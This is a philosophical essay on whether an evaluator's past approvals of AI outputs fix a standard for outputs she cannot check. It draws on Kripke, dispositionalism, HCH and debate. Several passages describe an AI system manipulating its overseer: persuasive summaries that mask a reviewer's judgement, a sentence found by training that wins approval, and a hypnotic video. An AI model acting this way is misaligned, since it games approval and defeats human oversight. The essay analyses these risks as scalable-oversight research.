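The company could ask the reviewer which rule she meant. She will probably say, "I approve a patch if there is no flaw in it." Kripke's sceptic will then ask what she meant by "flaw". She may have meant a mistake in the code, or whatever competent reviewers object to. Her past uses of the word fit both meanings, because a competent reviewer would object to any mistake in a short patch. The sceptic can ask the same question about the words in any further explanation she gives.

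Writing the rule down for the AI system instead of training it on examples does not help either. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) make this argument about moral rules for machines, taking it explicitly from Wittgenstein. Their interpretation problem is that any rule or goal has unlimited interpretations, including valid ones that its writers would hate. A machine that must make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, and a clause against this would be one more rule to interpret. Badea and Artus also propose a "Law of Interpretative Exposure", according to which the danger grows with the machine's causal connection to the world, so a program that plays only Go can misread its goal without hurting anyone.

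Badea and Artus take their main example from American football. In the first half of the twentieth century, they say, players discovered the flying wedge, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. It broke no rule, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so the sport banned it. Badea and Artus conclude that values outside the rules, such as skill and flair, guide how people apply the rules, and that no one can write these values down as further rules. They want machines to learn the values by a method they call "Show, not Tell".

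The wedge example doesn't quite fit the problem. The players understood the rules as the referees did and found an unwelcome way of keeping them, whereas Wittgenstein's pupil reads the order "+2" differently from his teacher. A patch can go wrong in either way. It might have no flaw, by a definition everyone shares, and still ruin the company's business. Or it might pass under the merit rule and fail under the appearance rule, or the reverse. Badea and Artus's remedy also brings back the problem with the reviewer's verdicts, since showing a machine what people value means giving it examples, and her verdicts were examples.

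Another proposal is for the system to ask people what they want whenever a new situation is unclear, and to let them choose how it asks. Researchers who work on value extrapolation, which means extending human values to situations they don't yet settle, have doubted that this removes the need to extrapolate. A robot that asks "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually wasting everyone's time, but the question is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. To ask at the right times, the robot already needs much of the information that asking was supposed to provide. Asking also gives people one more thing to judge by its appearance. A system might make an ordinary-looking video to persuade someone of a reasonable plan, using a colour scheme chosen because it hypnotises that particular viewer. He would see nothing odd and approve. In the reviewer's case, the system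 would have to identify which of its long patches are worth a question, and she would be answering about code she can't read.

### Programs that no procedure can certify

Computer science has a similar-sounding result, that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies results of this kind to a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether they may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe. Suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Pérez-Acle proves that no list of rules backed by evidence a machine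 can check will cover all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. Watching a program run will reveal if it opens the safe, but cannot confirm, for every safe program, that it never will.

In Pérez-Acle's setting, the gatekeeper knows the rule. Every program either opens the safe at some point or never does, but the gatekeeper has no method for telling which. Pérez-Acle describes this remaining obstacle as "computational, not informational". The reviewer's verdicts, by contrast, leave open which rule to apply, even where the rules are easy to compute. A computer could easily apply the length rule given a list of the short patches that have flaws, and quus is easy to compute. More time can also help the gatekeeper. If the rule concerns only a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can run those steps and see, however long that takes. Extra time might let the reviewer find the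 flaw in the long patch, but the company still wouldn't know whether her old verdicts expressed a concern with flaws or with what she could find.

An actual reviewer of 50,000 lines may well face both obstacles. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle he describes is not typical and comes mostly from programs built to exploit it. The rival rules need only a flaw that the reviewer would miss, not a specially built program.

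### Whether the argument proves too much

The case of the long patch relies on a distinction between checkable and uncheckable outputs, but Kripke's sceptical argument applies to both. The reviewer's next short patch is also new, and a rule that agrees with her first 1,000 verdicts and rejects every patch from the 1,001st on fits her record as well as the merit rule does. The sceptic can also challenge the word "checkable", because calling a short patch checkable assumes a standard of quality by which she judges it. If no fact settles what she means by "flaw", then no fact makes it true that she finds every flaw in short patches, and the example fails before we even consider the long patch.

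If the sceptic is right that nobody ever means anything by any word, approval of AI outputs is no worse off than any other use of language. Anyone who concludes from his argument that people can't align an AI system with human wishes should also conclude that they can't teach a child to add or order lunch. People do both, so reasoning this way is a bad guide to what people can do, although this doesn't show which of Kripke's premises is false.

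A defender of the argument about approval could make a narrower claim. She could grant that the reviewer means something definite by "flaw" when reading short patches, and doubt only that this meaning extends to patches the reviewer cannot check. This claim no longer casts doubt on the meaning of all language, but it needs a reason why a word's meaning should be limited to cases the speaker can check. In the reviewer's case there doesn't seem to be one. The reviewer understands what it is for one line to use memory that another has released, and she understands "somewhere in this patch". A longer patch makes such a pair of lines harder to find, but it doesn't change what she is looking for. So a defender who grants that "flaw" has its ordinary meaning on short patches has more or less granted the merit rule for long ones.

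The narrower claim works better for the sixty-year pension plan. Suppose an evaluator has approved many small budgets, and in each the option that produced the most benefit was also the fairest to the young. In the pension plan, the most beneficial option is not the fairest. She has never had to rank benefit against fairness, and the ordinary meaning of "a good plan" doesn't rank them either. We can see this gap without Kripke's sceptic because, as in the case of miasma, features that had always gone together separate for the first time.

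The stranger rival rules also matter more for machines than for people. Nearly everyone who learns to add from a few dozen examples goes on in the same way, so the sceptic's speaker never meets anyone who gives 5 as the answer to 68 + 57, and Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, is a rare exception. An AI system learns by other means and from other material, so we cannot assume that it will find the human continuation natural. This is a reason to worry about which rule a system acquires, but it does not support the claim that there is no fact about what the reviewer meant. On that claim, the argument from approval is exactly as strong as Kripke's. Someone who thinks that some fact makes the speaker mean addition can expect a similar fact to make the reviewer mean the merit rule, at least for flaws in code.

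### Standards and decisions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule for addition already determines the correct answer to every addition problem, including those nobody has done. Approval seems to have no comparable rule.

For code, there is often a fact that settles whether a verdict was right. Given a description of what the program should do, a patch either makes it do something else or doesn't, and if the patch caused a crash next year, the reviewer would acknowledge her mistake. For the pension plan, there may be no such fact. In that case the merit rule is hardly a rule yet, because "Approve if it is good by the standard she cares about" doesn't assign the plan a verdict until something settles what that standard requires. The rival rules are different ways of settling it.

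This difference does little to answer the sceptic. Quus also determines an answer for every pair of numbers, so the speaker can't show that she meant addition by pointing out that addition does. The difference matters more to a developer, who needs an independent standard to find outputs whose results are already established but unknown to the evaluator. He can use those outputs to tell the rival rules apart.

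Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, find a related difficulty with moral rules. They open with the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her three boys a list of rules before a dinner party and then found that they had eaten the daisies on the table, which no rule forbade. Seo and Thorson argue that a programmer can in principle translate a moral rule into a program, but that knowing whether he has succeeded is a separate problem. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that it takes a community to judge whether someone is following a rule, and for ethics there may be no community that everyone accepts. Anyone can consult the community of people who add numbers, but it is less clear whom to consult about a pension plan that favours the old.

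An evaluator whose approval rests on no standard may not need one. A person can often make something acceptable by accepting it, although a speaker cannot make 68 + 57 equal 5 by deciding that it does. When an editor chooses between two spellings for her magazine, neither is already the right one, and her choice makes one of them the house style. On this view, an evaluator who meets a new kind of output is free to approve or reject it, and neither choice would be a mistake about her earlier verdicts.

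This is right for some cases. When two pension plans balance the interests of young and old differently, and both fall within the range she has always found tolerable, she may simply have to choose. A system that treated her answer as a hidden fact about her and guessed at it would be making the choice for her.

This fails as a general answer, first for the long patch. If she approves it, line 41,007 still uses memory that line 212 has released, and the program still crashes. Her approval depended on a false belief about the code. Most approval depends on beliefs in this way. People approve a bridge because they think it will stand, and they would withdraw their approval if they learned otherwise. Even for the pension plan, much of her decision concerns what the plan will do, which she knows only from a summary. If her decision settled what is right, the AI system that wrote the summary would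 have a large share in settling it.

She also cannot decide the cases one at a time, because the company may receive thousands of long patches and the system needs a target before it writes them. So she would have to state a policy in words, and the sceptic can then ask what makes those words require approving one future patch and rejecting another. A natural reply is that they require whatever verdict she would give if she were shown the patch.

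## The answer from dispositions: what the evaluator would approve

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, a readiness to respond in a certain way when something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that an object can have a disposition whatever it actually does. People have dispositions too: the reviewer has given 1,000 verdicts, but she is also disposed to give one on every short patch she hasn't seen. According to the dispositional answer, the correct extension of approval gives each patch the verdict she is disposed to give.

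Her dispositions exclude some rival rules that her record could not. One of these matches her first 1,000 verdicts and rejects every patch after that. If someone showed her a flawless 1,001st patch of 200 lines, she would approve it, so that rule isn't hers. The original version of quus fails in the same way, because Kripke's speaker was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her for 68 + 57.

Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, uses an invented word to explain the appeal of the dispositional answer. (Kripkenstein is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) Suppose people use "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe, and then they come across a shade they have never seen. Their past uses of the word don't settle whether the new shade is karatakai. But each of those uses showed only one of their countless dispositions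 concerning the word, and they were already disposed either to call this shade karatakai or not to. Guardo finds this idea natural but rejects it.

Paul Horwich has developed the dispositional answer most systematically, in work going back to 1998. John Heil and C. B. Martin defended it in the same year, and most recent critics discuss a version that Jared Warren published in 2020. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, gives a general formula for such views. Slightly simplified, it is this:

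A speaker means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, she is disposed to answer with their sum when someone asks her for it in conditions C.

The corresponding formula for approval is that an output deserves approval if and only if the evaluator is disposed to approve it when someone shows it to her in conditions C. The description of C can't mention what she means or intends, because the formula is supposed to explain that.

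If the conditions C exclude nothing, the formula for approval is the appearance rule. The long patch would pass, despite the memory error in lines 212 and 41,007. So a defender who thinks the evaluator meant the merit rule has to find conditions C under which her dispositions match it.

### Patches too long for her to judge

Kripke's first objection, the finitude problem, is that a speaker's dispositions don't cover all of addition. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had heard the question, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. Kripke therefore redefines quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and to give, say, 5 for all other pairs. All her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. Guardo notes that the problem's name is a little misleading, because she could have infinitely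 many dispositions concerning "+" that still covered only a finite part of addition.

The reviewer's dispositions refute a length rule with a cutoff at 500 lines, since she would presumably read a flawless 600-line patch and approve it. But the sceptic can move the cutoff to the longest patch on which she would reach any verdict. If checking a patch properly means comparing every pair of lines, and each comparison takes her one second, a 500-line patch takes about 35 hours. A 50,000-line patch takes about 119 years at eight hours every day, so she would die before reaching a verdict.

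The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, he argued, a speaker has an extended disposition to give the sum of two enormous numbers, which is the answer she would reach by repeating, often enough, the procedures she is disposed to use.

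The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections to this. The first is that using a procedure already means following a rule, and whether the speaker follows a rule is the question. The second, from Paul Boghossian, is that the speaker has to be changed in a way the glass does not. We can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri with its physical structure unchanged, but to imagine the speaker adding numbers that no human brain can hold, we have to alter her, perhaps by giving her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

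Guardo makes a similar point with a cup cut from diamond. The cup would break if someone gave it the structure of ordinary glass and then struck it, but this has no bearing on how fragile it is now. Likewise, if meaning something is a state a speaker is really in, it has to depend on properties she has, not on properties someone could give her.

A patch of 50,000 lines is a milder case than a number too large for any brain. The reviewer could in principle get through it if she lived long enough and had enough paper, and Guardo accepts that imagining a longer life and a supply of paper leaves a speaker's brain as it is. He adds that this would not cure a habit of making mistakes. For someone who wants to judge long patches, then, finitude may be the smaller problem. (Warren's own reply to the finitude problem is to build the disposition for a long sum out of dispositions for its single steps,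 which is a different kind of answer.)

Arvid Båve thinks that philosophers have wasted effort defending the view that people are disposed to add every pair of numbers. In *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, he compares that view to the idea that a person means prime by "prime" only if she can tell, for every number, whether it is prime. Nobody can do that, yet people understand the word. He suggests that understanding consists in being ready to accept something easy and obvious.

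Båve works this out for the concept of conjunction, which people express with "and". A person has the concept if she would make certain inferences at once, such as inferring "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", provided that she considers the inference and has no motivating reason against it. A motivating reason is whatever would move her to hold back, even if it is a bad reason. So a logician whose eccentric theory leads him to refuse an inference that everyone else accepts can still have the concept. Sentences too complex for anyone to consider are not counterexamples, because the condition covers only inferences that a person considers. The inferences are so simple that people hardly ever get them wrong, except when a neuron misfires. The final version of the theory allows for such errors by requiring only that people make the inferences often enough in these circumstances.

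Båve doesn't discuss approval, but his idea fits the reviewer's case well. If someone shows her lines 212 and 41,007 side by side and tells her that they run in that order, she will immediately call this a flaw. Perhaps her meaning what she does by "flaw" consists in reactions like this one, not in any readiness to judge whole patches. The merit rule would then follow for patches of any length, because a long patch either contains such a pair of lines or doesn't.

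However, the sceptic can ask what makes her reaction to two lines apply to a pair in a patch she could never take in. Båve's conditionals also cover propositions too complex for a person to consider. He says that in the nearest possible situation in which she did consider them, she would have to draw the inference. She could presumably consider some of them only with a larger mind, and then Boghossian's objection applies again. Båve's idea is also hard to extend to the sixty-year pension plan, because nobody has suggested an obvious judgement about two of its details that would show whether "a good plan" puts benefit before fairness.

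### Mistakes she is disposed to make

Kripke's second objection, the error problem, is about numbers that the speaker can add. Some people make the same mistake again and again. A man who always forgets to carry, for example, is disposed to answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", then he means a function like addition without the carrying, and 28 is the right answer for him. He can't be making a mistake, because whatever he is disposed to say is correct by definition.

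Suppose the reviewer can get through 2,000 lines in a day but always skims the last file and misses any flaw in it. The simple dispositional answer implies that a flaw in the last file isn't a defect by her standard. But if a colleague pointed out the flaw, she would say that she had missed it.

Warren's repair is to count only some of her dispositions. He requires three things of them, none of which mentions meaning:

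- The conditions are normal, so that nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with her general cognitive functioning. She isn't drunk, exhausted or breathing a gas that affects her mind.
- The disposition is general, so that she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations.
- The disposition is stable, so that the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more and more independent attempts.

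He has to explain what counts as interference, since oxygen affects people's thinking but nobody would say it interferes. He says oxygen is part of the normal situation because human cognitive mechanisms evolved in air that contained it. On his account, a speaker who forgets to carry in the seventeenth step of a long sum has made a mistake if, in normal situations, she has a stable and general disposition to carry there.

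The repair helps with the reviewer's occasional slips. If she approves a flawed 300-line patch at two in the morning but would reject it on nineteen out of twenty rested mornings, her approval was a mistake by her own standard. The company can say so without asking what she meant by "flaw". A developer could even throw out the verdicts she gave when she was tired and train a system on the rest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the repair doesn't exclude the rival rules. If a speaker stably gives the sum in normal situations, she may mean addition and be right, or she may mean one of infinitely many functions like quus and be wrong on every large sum. It is hard to see how sobriety, rest and clean air could exclude all of these functions unless "normal" already includes that she means addition. Warren would then be assuming the meaning that the account was supposed to explain.

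Warren can reply that this begs the question against him. If meaning addition just is having these dispositions, then no one could have them and mean quus, just as there could be no water without hydrogen. But he would then have to show that the two are identical.

Warren admits that some errors may happen even in normal situations. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, asks what makes them errors. If the speaker's dispositions in those situations determine what she means, the answers she is disposed to give there can't be wrong. If they can be wrong, something other than these dispositions determines which answers are correct. Berg thinks that Warren has tried to find conditions in which errors don't occur, when he needed to explain what makes an answer an error.

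Berg's best example is a man who knows that elms and beeches are different kinds of tree, and that "elm" applies to only one of them, but who can't tell them apart and calls both elms. He does this consistently, on clear days, when he is sober and rested. Warren's account implies that he means "elm or beech" by "elm". Yet when a botanist corrects him, he accepts the correction, which would make no sense if he had been right all along.

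The long patch is a similar case. The reviewer reads it on twenty rested mornings and approves it every time, because she never connects line 212 with line 41,007. Her approval is general and stable, and nothing interferes with her thinking. Warren's conditions exclude tiredness, but her error comes from a limit on what she can notice, which is present every morning. On his account, the patch therefore deserves approval by her standard, and she ought to stand by her verdict when the program crashes, but she will say that she overlooked a flaw.

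Berg also has a more technical argument against the stability condition. A speaker "temporally quadds" if she uses quus on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and adds on all the others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, with 25 among the first 100 numbers, 168 among the first 1,000 and 78,498 among the first million. Someone who always gives the sum will therefore disagree with temporal quaddition in a proportion of cases that approaches zero, so by Warren's test she has a stable disposition to temporally quadd as well as to add. This may be a defect in Warren's wording more than in the dispositional answer, and a stricter definition of stability could perhaps remove it, but the trees are harder to deal with.

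### Why these dispositions and not others

The reviewer has many dispositions toward the same patch. She might reject it if she reads it alone in the morning, approve it if she reads it after a long meeting, and approve it with reservations if a colleague she admires has already praised it. She has all of these dispositions now, just as a man can be disposed to do a favour if asked politely and to refuse it if asked rudely. Guardo objects, in what he calls the Privilege Argument, that a defender of the dispositional answer must explain why one set of dispositions determines what she means and the others don't.

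The defender might say that the morning dispositions count because they give the right verdicts. This is circular, since a verdict is right if it fits her standard, and according to him the morning dispositions determine her standard. He might appeal to ideal conditions instead, but there are several ways to define them, and he would have to justify choosing one. Or he might say that the dispositions that count are the ones she has in her usual working conditions, but it isn't clear why they should count just because those conditions are common. If the company overworked her all year, her tired verdicts would become her usual ones, but few people would say that her standard for good code had changed.

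Guardo says this problem would remain even if Warren had completely solved the finitude and error problems. Warren would then have shown only that people mean roughly what everyone thinks they mean if certain dispositions determine meaning. He would still need to show that those dispositions do determine it. Guardo denies that he is holding the dispositional answer to an unusually high standard. Neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, with states of the neocortex can point to patients with brain lesions and to brain images to explain why that region matters. Guardo wants the same kind of explanation from Warren.

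A defender of the dispositional answer could point to how the reviewer treats her own verdicts. When she is rested, she withdraws verdicts she gave when tired, but she doesn't withdraw her rested verdicts when she gets tired. This asymmetry is a fact about her, and it picks out the rested verdicts without assuming that they are right. This is probably the most promising reply to Guardo, but it depends heavily on what would change her mind, and the patch itself could change it.

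### When the patch changes the reviewer

The simplest theory of dispositions is that a thing is disposed to respond in some way if it would respond in that way when tested. C. B. Martin, who defended the dispositional answer with Heil, found a counterexample. As *Teleological Dispositions* describes it, a wire is attached to a device called an electro-fink. The wire isn't disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but the device gives it that disposition as soon as one does. Working in reverse, the device removes the disposition from a wire that had it. Either way, the test shows the opposite of what was true of the wire before. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) calls a disposition "finkish" if the stimulus that should trigger it would make it go away.

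A mask leaves the disposition in place but prevents it from showing. A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it. If someone swallows it and then takes an antidote in time, he survives, although the poison is no less poisonous.

Both things can happen when a system shows the reviewer a 50,000-line patch. She can't read all of it, so she will rely on whatever comes with it, such as code comments, a summary and a list of the tests it passed. If she reads in the summary that a tool has checked every use of memory, she may stop looking for memory errors. She is still disposed to reject code that uses freed memory, but the summary masks the disposition. If the comments convince her that using freed memory is harmless on modern machines, reading the patch has removed the disposition. And if she had no disposition concerning a patch of this length, a persuasive summary may create one, as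 the device does with the wire.

This is a serious problem for the dispositional answer, because the system that wrote the patch also wrote the summary. Suppose it submits the same code twice, once with a confident summary and once with a dull one, and the reviewer would approve the first and reject the second. Then she has no disposition toward the code alone. If an output deserves approval whenever she would approve it on seeing it, the system can make its output deserve approval by describing it well.

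One repair for the wire, which *Teleological Dispositions* develops from Lewis's work, is to ask what the wire would do if a conductor touched it and its internal structure stayed the same. The corresponding question for the reviewer is what she would say about the patch if reading it didn't change her standard. An engineer can say which properties of the wire have to stay the same, but the defender would have to say which part of the reviewer is her standard, and the dispositions were supposed to determine that. He also can't require that nothing about her changes, since she has to learn what is in the patch to judge it. Some changes to her standard would even be improvements. For example, she might see from the code that a technique she had always rejected is safe.

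Warren's normal conditions don't help much here. A rested and sober reviewer who reads a persuasive summary is thinking as well as she ever does, and people have long persuaded one another. Delia Fara, whom *Teleological Dispositions* quotes, observed that masks, which stop a disposition from showing itself, are a "humdrum occurrence". For example, street noise keeps a tired person awake, and a car's brakes stop its wheels from rolling downhill. If "normal" excludes every situation in which something masks a disposition, it means little more than "situations in which the disposition shows itself", and the theory becomes trivial.

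David Manley and Ryan Wasserman constructed another counterexample, a concrete block with an Achilles heel. It withstands every blow from a sledgehammer except one of exactly the right force on exactly the right spot. Nobody would call it disposed to shatter, but if chance guaranteed that the next blow would be that one, the block would shatter if struck. Similarly, the reviewer might reject almost every description of a flawed patch but approve one that includes a particular sentence about its test results. Training a system to get her approval searches for outputs she approves, so it may find that sentence without anyone intending it to.

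Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. This helps in the reviewer's case, because the company could ask what she would say across many presentations of the same code, not just the system's own, and one lucky sentence would then count for very little. But someone has to decide which presentations to include and how much weight each one gets, so Guardo's question arises again. The proposal also doesn't help with the flaw that she would overlook however the system described the code.

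### Near cases and far ones

The dispositional answer fails for the long patch, but it is better than an appeal to past verdicts. Past verdicts alone leave 1,024 ways to extend the reviewer's record to ten unjudged patches. Suppose seven of the ten are only slightly longer than the ones she has judged, and she would give each a verdict that she wouldn't later withdraw. Her dispositions then settle those seven before she reads them, leaving only 2^3 = 8 possible extensions.

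Dispositions can also settle questions that a record of verdicts leaves open in principle. If the evaluator who approved the small budgets had to choose between benefit and fairness in another one, she might choose the fair option every time without hesitation, however the choice was presented. We could then reasonably say that she already put fairness first in cases of that size, although none of her verdicts showed it. For the sixty-year pension plan, though, her choice might well depend on which summary she read.

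Guardo would not accept even the near cases. In his 2023 article he argues that Kripke's sceptic can question a sum the speaker has answered many times, because always having said 125 doesn't by itself show that she meant 125. He is right about Kripke's challenge, but a developer who grants that people usually mean something by their words can set that challenge aside. For the developer, the useful distinction is between outputs on which the reviewer's reactions are steady and outputs on which she has no reaction, a mistaken one, or one that the output gave her.

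The two groups have no sharp boundary, and they don't divide exactly by length. The reviewer might misjudge a 400-line patch that came with a brilliant defence of its flaw, and she might correctly reject a 50,000-line patch with an obvious error on the first page. Her reactions are steadiest when she has only a little to look at. Although she has no trustworthy disposition about the long patch as a whole, she has one about almost any two of its lines that someone shows her.

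## The answer from small steps: hard verdicts built out of easy ones

Few people can add two thirty-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who has learned column addition can do it on paper. She adds the two right-hand digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a 1 if the result was ten or more, and moves one column to the left. She needs only 200 facts for this, because each column has ten possible digits on top, ten below, and either a carried 1 or none. According to the answer from small steps, her easy reactions to single columns settle what she means by "+" for numbers of any length. On the same view, the reviewer's reactions to a few lines at a time settle which long patches deserve approval, even though she can't judge a long patch as a whole.

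### Repeating and combining simple steps

The philosopher Neil Tennant thought it extravagant to demand that a speaker be able to carry out every addition. According to Podlaskowski's *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (2012), Tennant, who credits the idea to Jon Cogburn, proposed showing the speaker any stretch of a calculation and asking whether it is correct. Suppose the stretch has 67 above 15 and 82 below, with nothing carried in from the right. She checks that 7 and 5 make 12, so the 2 is right and a 1 carries over, and that 6, 1 and the carried 1 make 8. She doesn't need to know whether these columns are near the start of the sum or three million places along.

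Blackburn's extended dispositions rest on the same idea. The right answer to a long sum is the one a person would accept if she repeated her procedures often enough, even if she is not disposed to go on for that long.

Martin Kusch objected that people may become less reliable the longer they go on. Suppose someone adding a long sum gets each column right 999 times in 1,000. Her chance of getting 1,000 columns all right is about 37 percent, and for 10,000 columns it is about 1 in 22,000. If we take the right answer to be the one she would actually reach, we will usually get long sums wrong.

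Warren's version avoids this because it doesn't require her to do the whole sum. Guardo explains that Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. She has a simple disposition to give the sum of two small numbers immediately. She has a complex disposition to answer 3,997 when asked for 1,091 + 2,906, by working through the columns. When the numbers are so long that she would die before finishing, she still has a composite disposition, made up of linked dispositions to take each step. Guardo imagines someone who adds so slowly that he would die before reaching the fourteenth column of 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. In that column he would add 1 and 3, which he can do today. Together, his dispositions for the fifteen columns give 945,366,953,405,264.

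The answer from small steps is a good reply to a sceptic who keeps moving the cutoff in quus to just beyond the longest sum a person could finish. If she meant such a function, she would have to treat columns differently after a certain point, but nothing in the way she handles a column seems to depend on how many came before it.

### What links the steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Blackburn that using a procedure already means following a rule, and this objection seems to apply to Warren too. If the speaker explains that she carries a 1 whenever a column comes to ten or more, Kripke's sceptic can say that by "carry" she meant "carry, except beyond the millionth column", just as "count" might have meant "quount". Warren can answer that he is describing what she does, not relying on her explanation. When she sees a 7 above a 5, she writes a 2 and a small 1, and this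 description contains no word of hers for the sceptic to reinterpret.

But the description also has to include how one step leads to the next. Podlaskowski calls this the combination problem. Adding means taking the columns in order. A person with a wandering mind and almost no working memory might get every column right and still be unable to add, because she could not keep to the order. Podlaskowski calls her "arithmetically adrift". With enough columns, everyone is in her position. A speaker can add the digits in the trillionth column if shown it, but it is doubtful that she is disposed to reach it in the proper order. Pencil marks would help her keep her place, but she would still have to go on following them.

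He adds that some tasks have no small steps. Anyone who understands "and" can infer "p and q" from "p" and "q". If p is a sentence too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, the inference is still a single step, with no smaller part that anyone could manage. He calls this the input problem.

Podlaskowski wants to repair the answer from small steps by distinguishing idealising from abstracting. A physicist idealises a pendulum when she sets the size of its bob to zero, which is false. She abstracts when she leaves its temperature out of the model, without assuming anything false about it. She could choose many false values, but there is only one way to leave a property out. Podlaskowski therefore proposes to describe the speaker's handling of columns, and her habit of moving to the next one, while leaving out her memory and attention span. He argues that these affect her performance but not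 her competence. He thinks scientists should determine which traits to leave out, and he cites research suggesting that mental arithmetic uses brain systems that can be separated from those that limit memory.

This is plausible for addition, but the reviewer is a harder case. To see that line 41,007 uses memory that line 212 released, she has to remember line 212. If her memory affects only her performance, the flaw counts against the patch by her standard, as the merit rule requires. If remembering distant lines is part of her competence as a reviewer, an account that leaves it out no longer describes her standard. Brain research seems unlikely to decide between these descriptions, because they differ about what her job is.

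### One hundred parts

In AI research, the best-known scheme of this kind is Paul Christiano's HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person with a hard question may pass parts of it to copies of herself. Each copy may divide her part among further copies, and so on until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each person then combines the answers she gets back to answer her own question.

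Nobody can copy a person, so developers would have to approximate the tree by training. The researcher Beth Barnes described the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). First, the developer trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on larger tasks with that model as her assistant, and the developer trains a second model to imitate the two of them together. The second model approximates a tree with two levels. If the developer repeats this many times, the final model should imitate a very large tree.

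In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called the underlying assumption the factored cognition hypothesis. The hypothesis is that much of what an AI system knows can be supported by an argument that may be enormous but in which a human can understand each step.

Suppose the reviewer uses such a tree on the patch of 50,000 lines. She divides it into 100 parts of 500 lines and gives each part to a copy of herself, who finds every flaw in patches of that length. Line 212, in part 1, releases memory, which is normal there, so the first copy approves. Line 41,007, in part 83, uses that memory, which also looks normal, so that copy approves too. The reviewer at the top receives 100 approvals. If she approves whenever every part has passed, she approves a program that will crash, although no copy made a mistake about her own part.

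About 12.5 million of the patch's 1.25 billion pairs of lines lie within one of the 100 parts, so the copies have seen 1 percent of the pairs. The reviewer can cover every pair by cutting the patch into 200 blocks of 250 lines and assigning a copy to each pair of blocks. This takes 19,900 reviews of 500 lines each. One of the copies will see lines 212 and 41,007 together and reject the patch.

Other flaws would still get through. Three lines in three different blocks may cause a crash together even though any two of them are harmless. Or each of the 100 parts may delay the program's response by one millisecond. No copy objects to a millisecond, but together the delays make the patch too slow if the program has to respond within 50 milliseconds. To catch this, the reviewer has to add up the reported delays rather than only check that every report is favourable.

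Her verdicts on the parts don't determine which rule for combining them is right, so the problem of rival rules arises again. A developer could get some evidence by cutting short patches of, say, 500 lines into five parts and comparing her verdicts on the parts with her verdict on each whole patch. She would soon reject the rule "approve if every part passes". But if none of those patches had a flaw that appears only when three parts are combined, her verdicts would fit a rule that checks only pairs of parts just as well as a rule that checks every combination.

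She will say that she means any flaw, however many parts it takes to produce it. That is sensible, but her answer doesn't come from the small steps. It comes from her idea of what the whole program should do, and she judges every way of combining the parts by whether it would reveal a failure to do that. People accept column addition for a similar reason. The method is right because it always gives the number they would get by counting both heaps together, and they could prove this. Without that independent standard, the 200 facts about digits would only be rules for writing marks on paper.

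Addition is also unusually easy to divide, because to add one column you only need to know whether the column to its right carried a 1. Checking part 83 of the patch may require knowing almost anything about part 1, including which memory it released, what it renamed and how long it takes to run. The copies can write summaries for one another, but then someone has to judge whether the summary of part 1 contains everything that the other 99 parts depend on, which is a question about the whole patch.

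### Two systems arguing before a judge

HCH needs so many copies because nobody knows in advance where to look. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, leaves the search to AI systems. One system defends an output, another attacks it, and a person judges only the point where their disagreement becomes simple enough for her.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large set of changes to a program. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender works through the function line by line to show that it doesn't. The attacker then picks out one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library behaves differently. When the defender cites the documentation, the attacker replies that the company runs another version of the library.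 The judge now only has to look up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

In the reviewer's case, an attacker that has found the flaw can point to lines 212 and 41,007. It could also lead her to them by repeatedly halving the list of pairs of lines. The defender claims that no pair in the patch conflicts, the attacker chooses the half of the list that contains the conflict, and they continue with that half. After 31 rounds, one pair out of 1.25 billion is left. The reviewer would have missed this flaw if she had read the patch straight through, but she will recognise it when she sees the two lines together. Where the attacker can find the flaws, debate brings the appearance rule much closer to the merit rule.

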